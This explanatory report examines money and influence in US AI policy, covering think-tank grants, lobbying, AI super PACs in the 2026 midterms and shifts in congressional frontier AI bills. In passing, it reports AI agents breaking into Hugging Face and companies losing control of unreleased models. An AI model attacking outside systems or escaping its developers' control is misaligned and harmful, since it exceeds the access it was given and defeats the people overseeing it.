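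Critics doubted that California needed the verification system proposed in SB 813. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that lawmakers should first decide where verification was necessary. It also complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favored the voluntary approach in an earlier version of the bill but warned against deciding too soon what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

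### Who pays for the research

AI companies fund some of the organisations that judge their proposals. In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects in the United States and abroad, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The cash averages about $71,000 a project. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute, the Abundance Institute, the Tax Foundation and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute among the recipients.

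Most of the American projects deal with work, taxes, benefits and energy. The Institute for Security and Technology's project is more relevant to the frontier AI bills, because it will define warning signs that AI is improving itself out of control. The institute has also criticised OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, so taking the company's money evidently doesn't rule out criticising its policies.

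Chris Lehane of OpenAI called such organisations "laboratories of democracy" (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* criticised the policy paper behind the grants, accusing OpenAI of proposing ideas that it had helped to defeat in California.

The grants are too small to support a large think tank. They might have more effect on what researchers study, since more than 400 people and organisations responded to the call for proposals. OpenAI chose the broad questions, and none of the 14 projects is mainly about whether companies like OpenAI should need a licence.

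Other donors have given much more. The industrialist Charles Koch helped found the Cato Institute, and his foundations have long supported the Mercatus Center. ITIF and CSIS publicly list large technology companies among their supporters. On the other side of the debate, in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, which aims to give the public more say over the technology.

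Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. Its $36 million grant funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan adds that the next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. If so, safety researchers could depend on the share prices of companies they want Congress to restrain.

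Open Philanthropy has also funded an organisation whose staff helped write federal policy. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, had helped draft Biden's AI order, the source of the 10²⁶ threshold in later state laws. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND confirmed that its staff were involved and said it exists to share its expertise with policymakers. Politico's report doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for any particular rule.

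Industry supporters make similar accusations against groups that oppose data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) cites a finding that 12 such groups received more than $39 million from foreign donors. It also notes that Bernie Sanders's bill to pause new data centres came 107 days after more than 230 organisations asked for a moratorium.

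The institute promotes American computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the dispute. Its strongest financial example is a $1.255 million grant from the Wyss Foundation, founded by a Swiss billionaire, to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. The charitable arm signed the moratorium letter, but it mainly works on banking and finance. The grant doesn't show that the foundation paid for a campaign against data centres, and foreign money isn't needed to explain Sanders's distrust of large technology companies.

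In all these cases, money could have changed the recipients' views, or donors could have picked people who already agreed with them. A list of grants doesn't show which happened. There would be stronger evidence that money changed views if an organisation shifted its position soon after getting a grant while similar organisations without one did not.

### The coalition that OpenAI reportedly funded

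Secret funding is a different problem, because people can't allow for the interests of a donor they don't know about. In 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the hidden backer of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The coalition had asked child safety groups to support its proposals without telling them about OpenAI's backing.

The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader said that discovering this gave them "a very grimy feeling". At least two organisations withdrew their support, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The story is about advocacy groups rather than paid research, despite that headline.

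OpenAI and Common Sense Media had openly backed the California bill that the coalition promoted, and OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to the effort. The complaint is therefore about what the coalition told the groups it recruited. Gizmodo and Wilkins both rely on the Standard's reporting, and neither gives a figure for the coalition's own budget. A state filing, a contract or a statement from OpenAI could confirm how much the company paid and who decided not to mention its funding.

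OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published in June 2026, OpenAI said that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and should not pretend to be grassroots movements. The statement does not mention the coalition. If the Standard's account is right, OpenAI did not live up to these principles.

### Do companies win by supplying the evidence?

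One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this theory on public comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposed rules from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others, which left 2,664. They used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited.

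Companies cited fewer sources than most other organisations did. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited more sources than their member companies did, especially legal sources, so companies may leave some of the citing to them.

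Commenters of all kinds often cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 companies.

The results count against the idea that companies dominate through the amount of evidence in their comments, though well-known companies may not need to cite evidence to have influence. They are much weaker evidence about who gets their way, because Tran and colleagues did not measure how the comments affected regulators. They also cite earlier research on other subjects in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules.

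The researchers also suggest that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options that officials consider. The data can't establish that, because they did not record which policies each comment supported, and an organisation can cite many sources in support of a single option.

An agency may mention a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

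Members of the public may have even less effect. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined 326 comments on a 2024 federal request about open AI models. Individuals sent 74% of them and companies 9%, but the researchers saw little sign that officials had responded to the comments. The agency did decide against immediate restrictions on open models, the outcome many anonymous commenters had wanted. Several companies wanted it too, so the decision doesn't prove that the public had influence.

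### Who testifies, and do senators repeat it?

Experts speak to lawmakers directly at hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the statements by theme and found that industry witnesses promoted three ideas that senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it.

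Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but that depends on who counts as industry. Her appendix lists eight of the 21 only under industry. The total rises to 13 with those she lists under both industry and research, or as former industry staff. Some of the 13 were critics of the companies, including the psychologist Gary Marcus and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

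It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Leach illustrates inevitability by quoting William Dally of Nvidia, who said the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, that September, so Booker can't have got the phrase from Dally's testimony.

The hearings did not persuade every senator to favour light rules. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models. Leach's study shows which ideas were common at the hearings. To show that senators got these ideas from witnesses, a researcher would need to compare what senators said before and after the testimony, ideally using senators who missed it as a comparison group.

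### Do the two parties read the same research?

A think tank that hopes to persuade both parties also faces the problem that the two political sides rarely cite the same research. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang compared the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both sides, according to Tran and colleagues.

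The study covers policy in general, so the overlap on AI could be larger or smaller. Citations also don't show whether a paper changed anyone's mind or only supported a decision a committee had already made. Still, the small overlap suggests that one good study is unlikely to settle an argument in Congress. That may help explain why OpenAI's grant to the American Enterprise Institute funds a joint project with the liberal Urban Institute, whose name could make Democrats more willing to read the results.

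### What insiders say about capture

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. On this account, companies have most of their influence before anyone votes on a bill.

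The interviews predate the state laws, the 2026 federal drafts and the White House accord, and they record what experts believed was happening. Answers from 17 people can identify methods worth investigating but can't show how often each one works.

A newer study, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. This longer list helps investigators know what to look for. To find out whether one of the patterns changed a particular bill, they would still need the drafts, the meeting records and an account of what the sponsors had planned to do anyway.

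## What lobbying and election spending have bought

Federal law makes companies report much of what they spend on lobbying and elections, while job changes and quiet agenda-setting leave few public records. AI money in Washington has grown quickly since 2023, but its effects are much harder to determine. Many companies and investors most want a federal override of state AI laws, and they still didn't have one by December 2026. Most of the candidates that AI super PACs backed in close November races lost.

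### Spending on lobbyists

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than three times as much as in 2024.

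Some of the money came from industries that see AI as a threat. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, spent more on lobbyists than Apple or Anthropic did.

In *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. If each lobbyist is counted once for every client they represented on AI, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

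Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year, when OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. But OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic had nearly tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

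OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Company totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so Meta's figure includes its work on privacy and children's online safety.

### What a lobbying report leaves out

In the last quarter of 2025, the firm Crossroads Strategies filed a lobbying report for the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Tanglis and O'Grady cite the filing as evidence that the coalition's lobbyists approached the White House.

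The firm did not have to say which White House officials it met or how much of its fee was for each subject. Someone who searched only for reports with OpenAI or Anthropic as the client would miss this one.

Some work for the coalition doesn't appear in lobbying reports. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents the coalition in rule-making discussions at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate also advises a defence company on how to talk about AI. It has not registered to lobby for that company, so it doesn't disclose the fee.

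Totals for AI lobbying vary because groups count different things. Bloomberg Government adds up what outside firms earned and leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. It also includes a firm's whole fee when a report lists AI among several subjects, because firms don't have to divide the fee by subject.

If a hospital chain paid a firm $60,000 a quarter to lobby on Medicare, tariffs and AI, Bloomberg's total would include all $60,000. If Microsoft had ten employees who lobbied only on AI, the total would leave out their cost. Public Citizen would count each of the ten, but it would give the same weight to a hospital lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI.

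Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put total lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026.

Even estimates of lobbying spending by the same companies can conflict. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million combined and Nvidia below Anthropic. Both can be right only if Nvidia spent about $2.9 million, Anthropic spent slightly more, and OpenAI spent less than $300,000.

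That is very unlikely for a company that spent $2.22 million in half a year. The two counts may treat outside firms differently. A company's own report generally includes what it paid those firms, so anyone who adds the firms' reports to the company's will count some money twice.

### Who pays for the AI super PACs

The AI and cryptocurrency industries spent about $250 million on the 2026 federal elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* by the technology writer Molly White (2026). Crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, and AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68. Reuters put the crypto figure higher, at roughly $200 million, in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026).

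The largest AI super PAC network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and wants a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

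The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It copied this design from Fairshake, the main crypto network, and the two share a strategist, according to White's publication, Citation Needed. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI.

In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Around the middle of the year, its three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed. Its affiliated nonprofit may account for some of the difference, but the nonprofit doesn't publish enough information for outsiders to check.

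The network's spending is also partly hidden. The Intercept reported that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has one arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's 501(c)(4), Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026).

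Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition probably matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on campaigns. The nonprofit has also received $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

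Meta set up four committees of its own. At the time of the tracker's count, two held $65 million but were dormant, and the other two had spent $1.9 million, mainly on state races in Texas and Illinois. Companies that dislike state laws have good reason to spend on state races. By August, more than $20 million in AI money, most of it from Meta and Google, had gone into these races, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. White's $79 million figure excludes this money because it covers only federal races.

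Innovation Council Action, which also opposes regulation, pledged around $100 million, and its reported donors include the Winklevoss twins, who made their fortune in crypto (The Next Web (2026)). It can't have spent most of that on federal races through super PACs. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general election races by late October. Subtracting those amounts from White's $79 million leaves at most $21 million for everyone else.

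### Why the advertisements seldom mention AI

Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology investment that would help "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. Fortune (2026) reported that in Illinois that month, AI and crypto committees promised Democratic voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump.

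By August the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, most of which did not discuss AI.

A political committee that wants friendly lawmakers only needs its candidates to win, so it advertises on whatever issues will move voters in the district. Few people choose a member of Congress because of AI policy, and an advertisement promising to protect AI companies could put many voters off. The candidate knows who paid for the advertisements even if voters don't, but a committee that wins this way can't claim that voters endorsed its AI policy.

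The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th District, which covers much of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to take the seat.

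Stan reported that in Bores's House primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

The attacks on Bores mostly avoided his AI law. Some criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

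Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Lasher might have won anyway, since he had the support of his former boss, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

Bores lost despite Public First's larger budget. The attacks on him may still have made a difference, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Public First's spending because each network was reacting to the other. If Leading the Future had stayed out, Bores would have faced fewer attacks, but Public First would probably have spent much less on him.

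People on both sides played down the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future had not celebrated. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

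Bores, who lost the primary, said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. His loss gave him a reason to say so, but the race did get far more national attention than most House primaries.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent money on the following nine competitive November races that had a result by the next morning. The sums come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

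| Race | AI money | Winner | Did the group's side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: over $4 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) | No |
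| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Josh Turek (Democrat) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Adam Hamilton (Democrat) | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) | No, but Marques won the primary |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) | Leading the Future no, Guardrails Alliance yes |
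| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts | Yes |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. American Mission also supported Aaron Flint, the Republican in Montana's 1st District, where the race was still too close to call.

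In the competitive races decided so far, White found that crypto and AI committees had put $74.7 million behind the losing side and $28.3 million behind the winning side. AI groups spent only about $7 million of the losing money. Crypto committees spent more than $64 million trying to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning back a Senate seat in Ohio. They also lost a House race in Wisconsin and a Senate race in Texas, where White lists no AI money.

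Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The results are therefore a much better test of crypto spending than of AI spending.

The party totals can mislead too. White found that AI groups spent $50.2 million in ways that helped Democrats and $28.8 million in ways that helped Republicans. But an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as help for that candidate's Democratic rivals, so the Democratic total includes more than $20 million from the fight over Bores, which had no bearing on which party would control the House.

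### How safe seats inflate a win rate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or roughly 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reviewed the races and found that most had never been in doubt.

If favourites always win, a committee's win rate depends on *s*, the share of its races in which it backs a favourite, and *w*, the share of the other races that it wins:

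win rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). That gave it an overall win rate of 91%, but the rate would still have been 80% if it had lost every competitive race. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

AI groups also backed favourites. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. In a Massachusetts primary, Think Big put more than $700,000 behind Dan Koh, who led by 15 to 20 points. The network also promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News. All three faced primary challengers, so their nominations were less certain than their general elections.

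Spending on a sure winner can still be useful to the donor, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. Direct gifts to candidates in safe seats, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, can be useful for similar reasons. AI companies' political committees and executives gave Johnson $108,887 and Jeffries $104,300, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

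Donors who give nearly equal sums to opposing leaders probably want access to whoever is in charge. The gifts don't seem to guarantee agreement, since Senators John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján received $73,027 and $89,050, and both have called for a Senate committee devoted to AI.

### Has the money changed what Congress does?

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The timing is consistent with this, since the number of AI lobbyists has almost tripled since 2022 and Congress has passed no broad AI law. But companies also hire lobbyists in response to bills, and POGO counts at least 99 AI bills introduced in this Congress. The Senate's 60-vote rule and reluctant Republican leaders would have stopped many of those bills even without the lobbying.

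Some of the money supports regulation. Anthropic lobbies for binding rules, and Public First outspent Leading the Future in the biggest race of the year. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Individual bills provide better evidence of influence. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement after opponents complained, and the Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the GUARD Act during an industry lobbying campaign. But the companies and investors who wanted to preempt state laws failed to do so through the 2025 tax bill, the defence bill or the June 2026 draft. They have been better at weakening bills than at passing them, perhaps because a bill's opponents need to win at only one stage.

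Many super PACs may care more about frightening other lawmakers than about winning a particular seat. White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that Bores would have had little effect as a junior member of Congress. She thought a major aim was "sending a message to other candidates" who might support stricter rules.

Deterrence is hard to detect, because a member who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. It clearly hasn't stopped everyone, since members of Congress proposed three serious frontier AI bills in the months after Bores lost. Most of the sponsors hold safe seats, but a safe seat offers little protection against a well-funded primary opponent.

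Utah Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop his AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won, Axios reported.

The crypto industry's election spending has been tested for longer than the AI industry's. Its super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, and many lawmakers had reason to fear being next. Yet Democratic opposition stopped the industry's main bill in the Senate in September 2026, weeks before the midterms, Lang and Price reported. If Fairshake couldn't frighten enough Democrats into backing its industry's bill, the smaller AI networks would probably struggle to do the same for theirs.

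Researchers could look for signs that AI super PACs deterred lawmakers by comparing members of Congress who expected a serious primary challenge with those who didn't. If the PACs had that effect, the first group should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills after June 2026 than before, while the second group sponsored about as many as before.

### Did the spending backfire?

Sledge's sources think the networks avoided close races in the autumn because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece in the magazine *In These Times*, argues that the industry largely lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

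That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats also won close races that AI groups had left alone. If the money caused a backlash, voters who learned who was paying for the advertisements would turn against the candidate more than similar voters who didn't. Leading the Future may also have held back because it expected a bad year for Republicans.

### What the networks say, and what a defeat proves

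Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But Marques, whom it had supported in Alabama, also lost, as Bores had in June. Most Republicans backed by either network lost their close races. Democrats' strong national performance explains that pattern at least as well as voters' views on AI do.

Leading the Future claimed early wins during the primaries, and it can fairly point out that Bores will not be in Congress. But in October Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the group's largest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

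Altman may be right, but defeats alone can't establish it, because advertisements can persuade voters without changing who wins. Suppose the advertisements in South Carolina persuaded one voter in a hundred to switch from Andrews to Graham. Graham would gain one point and Andrews would lose one, narrowing the gap by two. If Graham would otherwise have lost by five points, she would still have lost by three.

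In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections. They found more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, so the AI networks were probably right to spend most of their money there.

Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. The next Congress's votes on state AI laws will give a better idea of what its spending achieved. But the money may have gone to people who already agreed with the donors, as with grants to think tanks.

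## Did advocacy or events change Congress's mind?

In June 2026, the leading House proposal on frontier AI would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. By early December, all three serious bills would leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would also let the government block a dangerous model. Possible causes of the shift include alarming incidents, public opinion, organised pressure and the Democrats' election victory.

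Neither chamber has voted on any of these bills, so the shift is in what a few sponsors propose. The sponsors have also changed, since Obernolte led the June draft with Trahan but hasn't formally joined her revised bill.

### What happened, and when

| 2026 | Outside Congress | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces that its Mythos model is exceptionally good at hacking | Trahan later gives this as a reason for backing a federal bill |
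| June | The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 (12 June) | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft that would freeze state laws (4 June) |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; AI company employees publish an open letter (28 July) | The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws and lets Commerce suspend a model (23 July) |
| September | Company leaders call for a slower pace of AI development | A Senate draft would block unsafe models but still override state laws |
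| November | Democrats win both chambers (3 November) | Trahan and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors announce bills that spare stronger state laws (19 November) |

Bills included the power to block models before the election, but sponsors of the main bills did not fully give up on overriding state laws until after it. The two changes may therefore have different causes.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Whistleblowers also came forward during the summer. The coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the incidents, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, according to ARI.

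### Did the incidents do it?

If incidents changed lawmakers' minds, we would expect lawmakers to have acted soon afterwards, cited the incidents and written rules to address what had gone wrong, and much of this happened.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, and wrote that its hacking abilities had motivated her, according to Bullock. Bullock also saw a change in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Democratic pressure is unlikely to explain that change.

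On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to act. They cited the Hugging Face attack and urged Congress to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Her office also mentioned the warnings from AI company leaders and researchers. Don Beyer cited both the attack and the warnings again in November when he released the SAFE AI outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The attack also led Suhas Subramanyam to ask for language on containing models.

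The incidents don't explain the change on state laws nearly as well. Mythos led Trahan to accept a freeze on those laws in exchange for a federal bill. Stan reported that in mid-September, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, Senate negotiators were still considering a draft that would override state laws. An alarming incident can make a member want a federal law quickly, and giving up state laws is one way to get the other party's votes.

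It is also unclear which incident most influenced the proposed power to block models. The sponsors had been revising their draft since early June, so they may have chosen that power before the Hugging Face attack. The withdrawal of Fable 5, eight days after the draft came out, may have been at least as important, because it showed that officials would stop a model even without a law for that purpose.

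The timing of another July change doesn't prove that events caused it. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the FRONTIER Act's shorter deadline for reporting incidents "probably a good call" after that week's news. But New York and Illinois already had the same deadline, so the sponsors could have copied it even if there had been no new incident.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative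 than positive views in each.

Five surveys had similar results, so one pollster's wording is unlikely to explain them. But it is hard to tell from the answers how strongly people feel or what they want Congress to do. Quinnipiac's 73% includes both people who are very concerned and people who are only somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want federal licensing, stricter state laws or just more caution from companies.

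People can also agree with a poll question without giving anything up, whereas voters have to choose between candidates who differ on many issues. Suppose 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast, but only 3% choose a candidate mainly because of AI. If two-thirds of that 3% want stricter rules, the stricter candidate gets 2% of the vote from them and the opponent gets 1%. That one-point advantage could decide a close race, but it is far smaller than the 64%.

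Public opinion doesn't seem to have driven the change. Majorities of both parties' supporters were worried, so public pressure should have moved leaders of both parties. But in September Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and only one of the December bills had a Republican sponsor. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls can't have influenced the FRONTIER Act's introduction, because they came out after it. The summer's incidents may have caused some of the worry that the polls measured.

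Some members now talk about voters. In *Transformer*, Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the AI safeguards voters want, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran told his party that safeguards could help it win in 2028. But their articles appeared in a series on that election, so both members had an obvious reason to discuss votes.

### Opposition to data centres

Data centres give people a more direct reason to vote on AI because they affect electricity bills, water and noise levels. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

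*The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November. This is stronger evidence than a poll, because the votes had consequences. But such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and most Americans had none to vote on. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) also linked a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District to the issue.

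Newsweek had rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI "booster" based on their votes and public statements. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. Republicans were also much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so a good year for Democrats would remove many supporters of data centres from Congress even if no voter cared about the issue.

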